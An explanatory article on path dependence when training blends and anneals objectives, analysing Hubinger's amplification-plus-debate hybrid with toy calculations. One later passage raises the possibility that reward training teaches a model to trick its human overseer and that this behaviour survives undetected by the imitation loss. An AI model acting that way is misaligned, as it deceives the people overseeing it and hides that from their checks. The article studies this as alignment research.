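# Path dependence when training schedules blend and anneal between different objectives

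## Blended and annealed objectives, and what it means to end in the same place

Developers often train a machine-learning model on two objectives at once and gradually shift the weight between them until only one is left. A robot controller, for instance, may begin by imitating recorded human demonstrations and finish by maximising a score. The first objective is there to speed up early learning or keep the model away from bad solutions. The final model may be the same one that training on the final objective alone would have produced, or the first objective may have a lasting effect on it. Researchers call the second case path dependence, because the result depends on the route training took.

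### The combined loss and its schedules

A neural network computes its outputs from a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written $\theta$. A loss function $L(\theta)$ turns each setting of the parameters into one number that measures how badly the model does on its training data. Gradient descent lowers that number in small steps. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) likens the procedure to walking downhill: find the steepest way down, take a step, check the slope again, and stop when the ground is level. In symbols, as in the review *Machine Learning* (2025), each step is

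$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{t-1}).$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ contains the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training is slow when the steps are too small, but steps that are too large overshoot the minimum or make the loss grow without limit. Large runs estimate the gradient from a small random batch of data at each step, so two runs with different random seeds take different paths even when all their other settings are the same.

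With two objectives, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta, t) = L_{\text{target}}(\theta) + \lambda(t)\,L_{\text{aux}}(\theta).$$

The target objective is the loss that is meant to be the only one left at the end of training. The auxiliary objective is the helper, and $\lambda(t)$ is its mixture weight at step $t$. Annealing an objective means reducing its mixture weight over training, usually to zero. (Practitioners also say "annealing" for learning-rate decay, the shrinking of $\eta$ towards the end of a run. That is a separate operation, though the two often happen together.) Four schedules cover most cases:

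| Schedule | Mixture weight | Loss at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-objective run | $\lambda(t) = 0$ throughout | target alone |
| Permanent mixture | $\lambda(t) = c$ throughout | target plus $c$ times auxiliary |
| Abrupt switch | $\lambda(t) = c$ up to step $k$, then 0 | target alone |
| Gradual annealing | $\lambda(t)$ falls from $c$ to 0 by step $k$ | target alone |

*Contrastive Learning through Auxiliary Branch for Video Object Detection* (2025) gradually anneals an auxiliary loss that trains a detector to give similar images similar internal representations. The weight on this loss falls linearly to zero at step $k$, after which only the detection losses remain. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a large language model is trained with an auxiliary loss for predicting several tokens ahead (a token is a word or a piece of one). This loss has weight 0.3 for most of pretraining and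 0.1 once learning-rate decay begins. Since the weight never reaches zero, the run ends on a mixture of objectives.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express the same idea with shares in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. Each data source has a share of the total weight at each step, and the shares sum to one. Staged training, which switches abruptly from one objective or data source to the next, is the special case that puts all the weight on one source at a time. An auxiliary share $w$ corresponds to $\lambda = w/(1-w)$, so $\lambda$ is infinite during a stage of purely auxiliary training.

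### The stages of language-model training

Language-model developers mostly train in stages, each starting from the parameters the previous one produced. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models, gives a sense of the relative sizes of these stages.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of web text, code and scientific writing. This stage uses most of the compute and gives the model most of its knowledge. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens.

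**Midtraining** keeps the next-token objective but switches to a smaller, curated mix of data (about 1.9 trillion tokens in the same model). *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a series of phases that refine the data, adapt the optimisation schedule and lengthen the context the model can read, so several things change at once.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate example answers to prompts. The loss has the same form as in pretraining but counts only the answer tokens.

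In **reinforcement learning (RL)**, the model writes answers, a program or another judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. RL need not come last. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers merged the results of five RL runs on different domains, then refined the merged model with SFT.

**RL from human feedback** is RL in which the score reflects human preferences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts it with RL on verifiable rewards, where the score depends on correctness in tasks such as mathematics or coding.

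Every switch between stages can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses an earlier skill as it trains on something else. Once $\lambda(t)$ is zero, no term in the combined loss penalises the model for getting worse at the auxiliary objective. Forgetting reduces path dependence, because if the model loses every trace of the auxiliary objective, having trained on it no longer affects the final model.

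A model can lose performance without losing the underlying knowledge, however. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a transformer (the standard network design for language) facts about two sets of fictitious people, then trained it only on new people whose facts overlapped with the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered even though none of those facts had reappeared, and then slowly eroded. A shift shared by all the model's internal representations had hidden the facts without erasing them. Testing the model only when recall was lowest would have wrongly suggested that the first stage of training had left no trace.

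### Path dependence

In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) use "path dependence" to mean how strongly a finished model's behaviour depends on the details of its training and on how learning unfolds. They treat it as a cluster of eight properties that they suspect, but have not proved, tend to occur together. One is variance across runs, which is how much the final models differ when only the random seed changes. Another is sensitivity to early interventions, which is how much the final model changes when someone deliberately alters only the early part of training, for instance by adding special examples.

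A commenter under the post pointed out that these two can differ. Nearly every random start might lead to the same outcome while a simple nudge still reliably leads to a different one, because the nudge can select a route that chance would almost never take. In the commenter's demonstration on a toy dataset, a two-layer network, 500 units wide, was trained for about 100 steps with an auxiliary penalty on the size of its parameters, and then without it. The boundary it drew between the two classes differed from the one it drew when trained without the penalty from the start, and remained in place for at least 5,000 steps. This is a pure example of the abrupt-switch schedule, but it is only one toy experiment, and 5,000 steps cannot show that the difference would last indefinitely.

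Another participant replied that they would not call this path dependence, because the path makes no difference across ordinary runs. The first usage is the useful one for annealed objectives, because a schedule is a deliberate intervention. Low variance between seeds is therefore not evidence that an annealed objective has no lasting effect.

The question here is narrower than Hebbar and Hubinger's because the final objective stays fixed and only the schedule of objectives leading up to it varies. The same question applies to the claim, made for some alignment proposals, that a hybrid scheme "limits to" a target method.

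### Four senses of "the same endpoint"

The endpoint of a run is the model it has produced when training stops. Two endpoints can be the same in at least four senses:

1. They have equal target loss.
2. Their parameters are close together, or at least lie in the same low-loss region.
3. They behave equally on inputs like those in training.
4. They behave equally off-distribution, on inputs unlike those in training.

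Identical parameters give all four, since they define the same function. Parameters that are merely close give nearly equal outputs on any particular input, but the size of the gap depends on how steeply the outputs vary with the parameters, and nothing in training has kept that slope small off-distribution. Sharing a low-loss region is a weaker condition still. Mode connectivity, the existence of a low-loss path between two models, guarantees low loss along that path but doesn't determine what the models do on inputs outside the distribution the loss is measured on.

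Two models that behave the same on the training distribution have the same target loss, provided the loss depends only on outputs. The converse usually fails, because two models can reach the same average loss with different mistakes. An exception is imitation loss at its minimum. Song and colleagues note that this loss equals, up to a constant, a distance between the data's probabilities and the model's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Two models that both reduced this distance to zero would have to agree on the training distribution, though real runs do not reach zero. Even maximum reward does not guarantee the same behaviour, since two models can earn it with different correct answers.

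Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the same divergence, token by token, between real language models that differed only in seed. The models converged sharply, then diverged sharply, then slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. Agreement on ordinary text therefore depends on scale and on when training stops.

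The gap between training-like and off-distribution behaviour matters most for safety. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They found that such models behaved very differently under stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging and language processing, and they list learning-rate schedules among the arbitrary choices that can determine the outcome.

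In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. The final losses all fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities, using only problems whose cities all lay in the Americas or all lay outside them. On held-out problems of the same kind, the median model scored 0.89. On problems that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and the models that failed had fitted the familiar problems just as well as the models that succeeded. The setting is synthetic and the differences came from the seed, so the result is not direct evidence about schedules. But it does show that equal loss and equal in-distribution accuracy do not imply equal off-distribution behaviour.

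Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a contrary result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, which studies models that start to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow task. They tried different learning schedules on one such task to look for alternative solutions, but found no strong cases of better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Underspecification allows different endpoints, but a given change of schedule may not reach them.

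Two models can also behave identically on every possible input while their parameters are far apart. In a transformer, one component compares tokens through the product of two matrices, called query and key. Doubling the first and halving the second changes the parameters but not the function the model computes. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) shows that two such models then train differently. When Kim rescaled matrix pairs in this way at a checkpoint of a 124-million-parameter model, the validation loss barely changed, but by the end of training perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 3.78 higher than in the unedited run. Two runs that behave alike when $\lambda(t)$ reaches zero can therefore still behave differently later in training.

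### Which runs to compare, and what to hold equal

An annealed run and a fixed-objective run finish on the same loss, so a difference between their endpoints that survives proper controls is path dependence. A permanent mixture finishes on a different loss, so its endpoint would differ from both even without path dependence. For example, take a single parameter $\theta$ with target loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and auxiliary loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$. Training on the target alone settles at $\theta = 0$, while permanently adding the auxiliary loss with weight $\lambda = \tfrac12$ moves the endpoint to $\theta = \tfrac13$. If $\lambda$ then drops to zero, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance by $1-\eta$, and the run returns to 0, the same endpoint as training on the target alone. An experiment in which a permanent mixture beats the target alone is therefore not evidence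 that an annealed run would keep the benefit.

The same example shows why any report of results should include the length of the final stretch. With $\eta = 0.01$, about 37% of the distance remains after 100 steps on the target alone, so a run that stops there looks path-dependent when it just hasn't converged yet.

A fair comparison keeps total data, compute, learning rate and random seeds the same. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026), a study of instruction-tuning data, comes close to this. It trains on two data sources in consecutive blocks, once in each order, with the same examples, number of steps and seed, and adds a control that shuffles the sources together. With three seeds per order, the smallest detectable effect is about 2 percentage points, and the study treats an effect as unresolved if its confidence interval includes zero. For one pair of sources, switching the order changed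 accuracy on a third task by 9.55 points. But the two orders end on different data, so the gap may reflect only which source came last. A test of path dependence in the narrow sense needs the same final phase in both runs.

Matching data between runs is difficult when only one has an auxiliary objective. If that objective uses its own data, matching the total gives the annealed run fewer target examples, while matching the target examples gives it more data and compute overall. One solution is to compare two schedules that use the same auxiliary data at different times and then finish with identical training on the target objective alone.

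The learning rate needs the same care, because it affects how much the endpoint depends on the route. Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, trained a model on the same data in several interleaved orders and found that the endpoints spread about five times as widely under a constant learning rate as under a decaying one. Taking $\lambda$ from 1 to 0 also halves the total weight on the two losses, which under plain gradient descent acts much like halving the learning rate. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, largely cancels this effect. When developers lower the auxiliary weight just as learning-rate decay begins, as in *DeepSeek-V4*, that run alone is not enough to separate the effects of the two changes.

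Yang and Park's sevenfold range came from seeds alone. Comparing one annealed run with one fixed-objective run could show a gap that large even if the schedule had no effect, so each schedule needs several seeds.

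## The claim that a hybrid scheme "limits to" a target method

Some proposals for building safe AI involve training a model on several objectives, only one of which the designers trust. They argue that if the other objectives fade out by the end of training, the safety case for the trusted one applies to the whole mixture. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher posting as evhub (2020), makes this argument in *Synthesizing amplification and debate* explicitly enough for a reader to check each assumption. His target objective is a form of imitation called imitative amplification, and his auxiliary objective is a reward for winning debates.

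### Imitative amplification, HCH and debate

Training a model only to imitate people does little to make it answer better than they do. Imitative amplification tries to get around this by letting the people use the model as an assistant. Let $\text{Amp}(M)$ be a human $H$ answering questions while consulting the current model $M$. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines imitative amplification as training $M$ to imitate $\text{Amp}(M)$, then repeating the process. When $M$ improves, the human has a better assistant, so the answers $M$ imitates should improve too.

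This process converges only when $M$ answers exactly as $\text{Amp}(M)$ does, which makes $M$ a fixed point of $\text{Amp}$. Paul Christiano calls this fixed point HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes Hugh, who has a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates how he would answer if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies, forming a tree. A commenter, Vaniver, gives the example of a conjecture that Hugh can't prove. Hugh asks for three lemmas that would be enough to prove it, the copy working on the first lemma asks for three smaller ones, and the proofs travel back up the tree.

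Hubinger wants HCH as the limit because people can reason about it. The tree contains only humans, whom the developers choose and instruct. The limit of debate is harder to reason about. Two copies of a model argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Debate is meant to make honesty the best strategy, because an opponent can expose a lie, but Hubinger considers it an open question whether honesty wins in the limit. Some positions may be easier to defend whether or not they are true.

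Rohin Shah explains the reason for adding debate in the Alignment Newsletter. A model that can't imitate perfectly must make errors, and a reward for good outcomes favours graceful errors over harmful ones, which the imitation loss doesn't necessarily do.

### The hybrid training procedure

In Hubinger's post, the debaters are copies of the amplified model, so each argument comes from a human with access to a recent frozen copy of $M$. One round of training goes as follows:

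1. Draw a question from the training distribution.
2. Ask the amplified model for its next argument, given the debate so far. Add the argument to the record, along with a trace of how the model computed it, so that later debaters can inspect the computation.
3. Ask whether this argument is a sufficient answer to the question. If it isn't, return to step 2.
4. Ask whether the even-numbered arguments were more helpful than the odd-numbered ones. The winning side receives a reward of +1 and the losing side −1.
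5. Update $M$ on a combination of three terms: the debate reward, an imitation loss and a penalty on catastrophic behaviour. The imitation loss is the distance between $M$'s answer and the amplified model's answer to the same question. The amplified model computes the penalty.

Developers could combine the reward and the imitation loss as a weighted sum, include the imitation loss in the reward, or maximise the reward subject to a minimum standard of imitation.

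Hubinger gives two ways to make the scheme limit to HCH. One is to anneal the weight $\lambda(t)$ on the debate reward to zero, so that only imitation remains.

The other way is to shorten the debates. If every debate stops after its first argument, no opponent replies, and Hubinger considers the result pure imitative amplification. This is exactly right only if a lone argument earns the same reward whatever it contains. If the judge can still mark it as unhelpful, the reward continues to train $M$ to win approval. Hubinger also likes the idea of letting debates end on their own where imitation works well and continue where it doesn't. But the mixture would then depend on the model's answers, and the debate reward might never disappear. The limit claim therefore depends on the developers forcing debates to stop early.

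Hubinger writes that with either method "it should be quite possible to enforce that this procedure limit to HCH", while training still benefits from the reward along the way. Hubinger repeats the claim in the overview for any RL reward combined with imitative amplification, using debate as the example.

The post also quotes Christiano's preference for training on both objectives at once, from a comment on *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*. Christiano imagines an agent and a question-answerer that improve together, with every gradient update affecting both, so that the question-answerer "knows everything the agent knows". He expects problems if developers first build a good agent and then fine-tune it to answer questions, because the answers couldn't draw on statistical regularities from the main objective. The question-answerer would then be less capable than the agent and couldn't supply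 a good reward function for it. This argument supports mixing objectives and, if anything, suggests that the schedule matters. It doesn't support the idea that one objective can later be removed without leaving any effect.

### Four steps from the schedule to the safety claim

"Limits to" covers several claims at once. To get from an annealed schedule to a safe endpoint, all four of these have to hold:

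1. The blended objective becomes the target objective.
2. The optima of the blended objective become optima of the target.
3. Training reaches one of those optima.
4. The target's optima agree in the respects that matter.

The claim that the objective changes to imitation is nearly true by construction. The exception is the penalty on catastrophic behaviour, because if it stays on, the final loss is imitation plus penalty. Hubinger argues that this does not change the theoretical limit, provided that some model can imitate HCH perfectly and also convince the overseer that it is not catastrophic. That holds for a penalty, because if one model minimises both terms, every minimum of their sum also minimises the imitation loss. But Hubinger also considers a constraint, which lets the model pursue reward as long as it stays within a fixed distance of HCH. Such a run never arrives at imitation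 alone, and its safety depends on how well HCH tolerates small deviations.

When both losses are fixed functions, mild conditions are enough for the hybrid scheme's optima to converge to optima of the target loss. If the target loss has several optima, theorems on annealed objectives show that a vanishing auxiliary term can still determine which one the scheme's optima converge to. Here neither loss is fixed, because the debate opponent and the answers $M$ has to imitate both change as $M$ changes.

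The last step rests on a concept that Hubinger calls being "outer aligned at optimum". Let $\ell^*$ be the lowest value that a loss $L$ can take over all possible models. The loss is outer aligned at optimum if

$$L(M) = \ell^* \;\Rightarrow\; M \text{ is at least trying to do what people want}$$

for every model $M$. The word "trying" leaves room for honest mistakes, which HCH would also make. Hubinger thinks the hybrid has a good chance of meeting this standard, or at least a similar chance to pure imitative amplification.

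The definition covers every optimal model, so it doesn't matter which one the schedule selects, and Hubinger doesn't have to show that an annealed run and a fixed-objective run find the same one. On a finite training set, however, the minimisers include models that imitate flawlessly in training but misbehave off-distribution. Hubinger therefore takes the limit over all possible inputs, which, according to a footnote in the overview, requires infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. The definition also doesn't cover models that fall slightly short of the minimum, as every real model does.

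Whether training reaches such an optimum is a separate question, which Hubinger assigns to inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that training produces a model that is really trying to accomplish the objective it was trained on. In the post he calls the hybrid's inner alignment "still quite questionable" and expects it to depend on the available transparency tools. Hubinger therefore claims that the objective can become pure imitation, that the limit of pure imitation is HCH, and that HCH is probably safe. He leaves open whether any particular run gets there, so "limits to HCH" is not a forecast of where a finite run will end.

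Hubinger's overview suggests how the auxiliary objective could have effects that outlast it. One safety check he considers is verifying that a model is myopic, meaning that it chooses its answers by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and not by their consequences. He warns that training even partly on a reward that isn't myopic could push the model strongly away from myopia, and that rewarding answers for their effect on a human could teach it to trick the human. On the other hand, having to present information usefully might make the model easier to oversee. He offers these as possibilities, without experiments. If a model did learn to choose answers by their consequences while $\lambda(t)$ was positive, it could go on doing so after $\lambda(t)$ reached zero as long as its answers on the training questions still matched the human's, since the imitation loss would not reveal the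 difference. Post-training runs that mix imitation with reward are the nearest available test of whether such behavior lasts.

The reason for adding the reward is also in tension with the plan to remove it. In the comments, Shah asked whether Hubinger wanted the reward to help the model learn good representations quickly or to guide the errors of an imperfect imitator. Hubinger confirmed the second. But an imperfect imitator still makes errors at the end of training, when the reward has weight zero. The reward can still improve those errors only if the final model depends on the path training took. The safety argument holds only if the final model doesn't depend on that path, at least in anything that bears on alignment.

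The two can be reconciled if the debate phase moves the model to a region where it imitates better than it would have after training on imitation alone. The annealed run and the fixed-objective run then end at different points, and someone has to show that they differ only in capability.

### The rock-paper-scissors objection

Shah also doubted that the hybrid would keep the benefits of debate. Debate is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and its supporters expect self-play to converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing strategy alone. They can then analyse the equilibrium and ignore the training process. Shah saw nothing in the hybrid that would force training to converge to that equilibrium.

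Hubinger replied that the debate game was unchanged. When developers anneal towards debate, self-play works as usual, and otherwise the debate reward is one part of the loss. Shah then pointed out that the arguments come partly from humans, who don't behave as if they were playing a zero-sum game.

His example is a model that advises a human on how to play rock-paper-scissors. The human dislikes paper and, when told to play it, plays rock instead a third of the time. The best strategy is still to play each move a third of the time, so the model has to recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. The human then plays paper on two-thirds of the paper recommendations, which is 33% of all games, and rock on the rest, which raises rock from 17% to 33%.

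Shah suggested that the problem might go away if the human is good enough, since $\text{Amp}(M)$ is supposed to be more capable than $M$. If not, $M$ might at least give advice that leads $\text{Amp}(M)$ to true and useful arguments, though he noted that this could conflict with training $M$ to imitate $\text{Amp}(M)$. Hubinger answered that he mostly wanted the process to limit to amplification, so he wasn't very worried if the debate equilibrium shifted. He also expected $\text{Amp}(M)$ and $M$ to become nearly the same in the limit in most cases, which would recover the debate equilibrium for anyone annealing towards debate.

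Shah's human is an exception to that expectation. Suppose $M$ now learns by imitation to recommend whatever the human actually plays. Each round moves a third of the paper recommendations to rock and leaves scissors unchanged. Starting from the 50–33–17 strategy, paper's share falls to zero, and the model ends up recommending rock two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third. An opponent who always played paper would win two games out of three. $M$ and $\text{Amp}(M)$ now agree, but they can agree only when $M$ never recommends paper, whereas equilibrium play requires paper in a third of games.

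Hubinger qualified his claim with "in most cases", and his main answer holds, because a scheme that ends on imitation doesn't need the debate equilibrium at the end. But imitation must still have a good limit of its own, and in this example the limit depends on where the model starts. A model that starts by always recommending scissors will keep doing so forever, because the human faithfully follows that advice.

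### A target that moves with the model

Ordinary imitation learning uses the same example answers throughout training, but in imitative amplification the model helps produce them, so the target can have several fixed points. The commenter cousin_it raised this under paulfchristiano's post. For example, HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes any human who reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined, even for a given human, if the queries are not well-founded, meaning some chain of consultations never ends. He wrote that if one of the solutions is bad, "you need to do work to rule it out".

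A toy calculation, meant purely as an illustration, shows when the start matters. Take one yes/no question, and let $m$ be the probability that the model says yes. The human passes the question to the model unchanged with probability $p$ and otherwise answers alone, saying yes with probability 0.8. The amplified model then says yes with probability

$$\text{Amp}(m) = p\,m + 0.8\,(1-p).$$

If each round of training copies this answer exactly, the new value $m' = \text{Amp}(m)$ satisfies

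$$m' - 0.8 = p\,(m - 0.8).$$

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from 0.8 by $p$. With $p = 0.9$, every starting value converges to 0.8, the answer the human would give alone. With $p = 1$, nobody contributes an answer, so every starting value is a fixed point.

| $p$ | Starting $m$ | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
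| 0.99 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Now suppose a debate phase came first and taught the model to always say yes, because judges found that side more persuasive. The second row for each $p$ shows the result after the debate reward is removed. Imitation erases the habit at $p = 0.9$, but at $p = 1$ the habit is permanent, even though the model has minimized a pure imitation loss. The scheme has still "limited to HCH" in that case, because every value of $m$ satisfies the definition of HCH. Such a target would be outer aligned at optimum only if all of those values were acceptable.

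The case of $p = 0.99$ is awkward in a more practical way. It has a single fixed point, so in theory the start doesn't matter, but a run of realistic length could stop well short of it. The imitation loss would give little warning. The gap between the model and its target is

$$|m - \text{Amp}(m)| = (1-p)\,|m - 0.8|.$$

A model that always answers yes is 0.2 away from HCH, but only 0.002 away from the answer it is trained to imitate. A developer who monitored only the imitation loss would conclude that training had nearly finished.

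Well-founded questions remove the problem, at least in theory. Richard_Kennaway, another commenter under Christiano's post, suggested that Hugh should ask the machine only questions that are smaller than his own in some well-ordered sense. The human then answers the smallest questions alone. One round of exact imitation settles those answers, and each later round settles the answers that depend on them. If the longest chain has $d$ consultations, all answers are settled after $d + 1$ rounds, and whatever the debate phase taught the model has no effect on them. A universal answer can't persist either, because the humans answering the smallest questions never read one.

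This guarantee requires a real human at the bottom of the tree, and human time is expensive. Hubinger notes that in practice the model can sometimes answer in the human's place, and more often when it is confident. In the toy calculation, this has the same effect as a human passing the question back, so each substitution raises $p$. If the debate phase left the model confident about a wrong answer, the human would check that answer less often than the others, and imitation would take longest to correct it.

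## Mathematical results: when the schedule decides the endpoint

Whether an annealed auxiliary objective affects where training ends depends mainly on how many minima the target loss has. If it has a single minimum and no other stationary point, every schedule ends in the same place once training converges. If it has many equally good minima, the schedule can determine which one the run reaches, and slow annealing then gives the auxiliary objective more influence over the endpoint than fast annealing. Examples with only a few parameters can show this exactly.

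Most of the theory concerns gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\nabla L_{\text{target}}(w) - \lambda(t)\,\nabla L_{\text{aux}}(w).$$

$w$ is the list of parameters. Time $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so at $\eta = 0.01$ one unit of time is 100 steps. A resting point of a loss is any point where its gradient is zero.

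### A target with a single minimum

Cabot (2004), in *The steepest descent dynamical system with control*, studied this flow for a weight $\lambda(t)$ that never rises and tends to zero. The proof tracks an energy, which adds up how far each loss is above its lowest value:

$$E(t) = \big[L_{\text{target}}(w) - \inf L_{\text{target}}\big] + \lambda(t)\big[L_{\text{aux}}(w) - \inf L_{\text{aux}}\big].$$

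Differentiating along the run gives

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -\left|\frac{dw}{dt}\right|^2 + \frac{d\lambda}{dt}\big[L_{\text{aux}}(w) - \inf L_{\text{aux}}\big].$$

Neither term can be positive, so the energy never rises, and it can't fall below zero. The parameters' squared speed therefore has a finite total over the whole run. If the run stays in a bounded region and the gradients vary smoothly enough, the speed must go to zero. Since $\lambda(t)$ also goes to zero, only the target's gradient is left in the flow equation, so it must go to zero too.

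This argument shows that the run ends up at resting points of the target loss, whatever the auxiliary loss was, and it doesn't need either loss to be convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). If the target has only one resting point, every such schedule reaches the same parameters as a fixed-objective run and therefore produces the same behaviour on every input.

Convergence still takes time. Cabot shows that if the target is convex with a sharply defined minimum, and the weight falls slowly relative to its own size, the remaining distance to that minimum is at most of the order of $\lambda(t)$. In the earlier one-parameter example, with target loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and auxiliary loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, the blended loss has its minimum at $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so a slowly annealed run is about 0.09 from the target's minimum when $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 0.01 from it when $\lambda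 = 0.01$.

### A target with many minima

Large networks usually have more parameters than their training data can determine, so many settings fit the data equally well. The smallest example is a model with two parameters that outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its target data is a single example, the input $(1,1)$ with answer 3. Its auxiliary data is the input $(1,0)$ with answer 1. The losses are

$$L_{\text{target}} = \tfrac12(w_1+w_2-3)^2, \qquad L_{\text{aux}} = \tfrac12(w_1-1)^2.$$

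Every point on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 3$ has zero target loss. Three schedules starting from $(0,0)$ reach three different points on it:

- Training on the target alone raises both parameters equally, because the target's gradient has equal components. The run stops at $(1.5, 1.5)$.
- Training on the auxiliary first changes only $w_1$ and leads to $(1,0)$. The target phase then adds 1 to each parameter, so the run stops at $(2,1)$.
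- Joint training with any fixed positive weight leads to $(1,2)$, the only point where both losses are zero. Both gradients are zero there too, so nothing moves when the auxiliary weight falls, whether it falls in one step or over a million.

| Schedule | Endpoint | Target loss | Auxiliary loss | Output on $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | $(1.5, 1.5)$ | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Auxiliary, then target | $(2, 1)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
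| Joint, then annealed | $(1, 2)$ | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The input $(1,-1)$ is orthogonal to the only target input, so the target data doesn't constrain a model's output on it. All three models fit the target distribution perfectly but disagree outside it.

Poor performance on the auxiliary objective is not evidence that training on it had no lasting effect. In the table, the run that trained on the auxiliary objective first finishes with an auxiliary loss of 0.5, the same as the untrained model and four times that of the run that never saw the auxiliary data. By that measure, it has forgotten everything, but its output on $(1,-1)$ is 1 instead of 0 purely because of the auxiliary phase.

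### Training in stages as a series of projections

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, explain the staged result in general. They study linear models with more parameters than the data can determine, trained to convergence on one task after another. Among all the solutions to the current task, gradient descent finds the one nearest to where the stage began:

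$$w_t = \arg\min_w \|w - w_{t-1}\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad X_t w = y_t,$$

where the rows of $X_t$ are the inputs of task $t$ and $y_t$ contains the answers. Each stage is thus an orthogonal projection onto the current task's set of solutions. In the example, $(1,0)$ is the nearest point to the origin on the line $w_1 = 1$, and $(2,1)$ is the nearest point to $(1,0)$ on the target's line.

Suppose some $w^*$ solves all the tasks at once. Evron and colleagues show that each stage then multiplies the remaining error by a projection matrix $P_t$, so after $k$ stages

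$$w_k - w^* = P_k \cdots P_2 P_1\,(w_0 - w^*).$$

The order of the stages matters because matrix products usually depend on order. One exception is when different tasks have orthogonal inputs. If the auxiliary input had been $(1,-1)$, the target phase would have preserved everything learned in the auxiliary phase, and swapping the two stages would not have changed the endpoint. Leaving out the auxiliary phase still would have.

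Repeating the stages removes the dependence on order, but it leads to the joint solution, $(1,2)$, rather than the endpoint of training on the target alone. Successive cycles of auxiliary then target training end at $(2,1)$, $(1.5,1.5)$ and $(1.25,1.75)$, and each cycle after the first halves the distance to the joint solution. (The second cycle coincidentally ends at the target-only endpoint.) Switching between the datasets every few small steps, without finishing either stage, approximates training on their average, so it also leads towards the joint solution.

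In general, each cycle of two such tasks after the first multiplies the distance to the joint solution by $\cos^2\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two lines (45° here). At 5°, 47% of the distance would remain after 100 such cycles. The losses would still be small, because nearly parallel tasks have nearly the same solutions. Evron and colleagues prove that when $T$ tasks with $d$ parameters repeat in a fixed cycle for $k$ stages, the average loss on past tasks is at most $T^2\min(1/\sqrt{k},\,d/k)$ for suitably scaled data. Convergence to the joint solution can be arbitrarily slow, so the parameters may still be far from it when the loss on every task is low.

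*Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) studies models that sort inputs into two classes. It shows that, with a very weak penalty on moving the parameters, each stage moves them to the nearest point that classifies the current examples correctly with a safety margin. Unlike in the regression setting, the solutions fill a whole region, so a stage that begins inside the region changes nothing. Because of this difference, a penalty that protects the parameters most important to earlier tasks, measured by Fisher information, prevents forgetting in regression but not in classification.

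### Slow annealing selects a minimum

The joint run in the example had reached $(1,2)$ before its auxiliary weight fell. Suppose instead that the model starts at $(1.5,1.5)$, where training on the target alone would leave it, and the developers add the auxiliary objective with a small weight and anneal that weight to zero. The target keeps the parameters very close to the zero-loss line, so the auxiliary can only move them along that line.

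Let $z = w_1 - 1$, so that a point on the line is $(1+z,\,2-z)$. The auxiliary gradient is $(z,0)$, and its component along the line is $\tfrac{z}{2}(1,-1)$. For small $\lambda$ this gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\tfrac12\lambda(t)\,z, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z(t) = z(0)\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\int_0^t \lambda(s)\,ds\Big).$$

The distance to $(1,2)$ shrinks by the same factor. Only the accumulated weight $\int\lambda\,dt$ matters, and a slower schedule accumulates more of it. If $\lambda$ falls linearly from 0.1 to zero at a learning rate of 0.01, the results are approximately:

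| Annealing steps | Accumulated weight | Share of distance left | Output on $(1,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 78% | −0.2 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 8% | −0.9 |
| 100,000 | 50 | under 0.01% | −1.0 |

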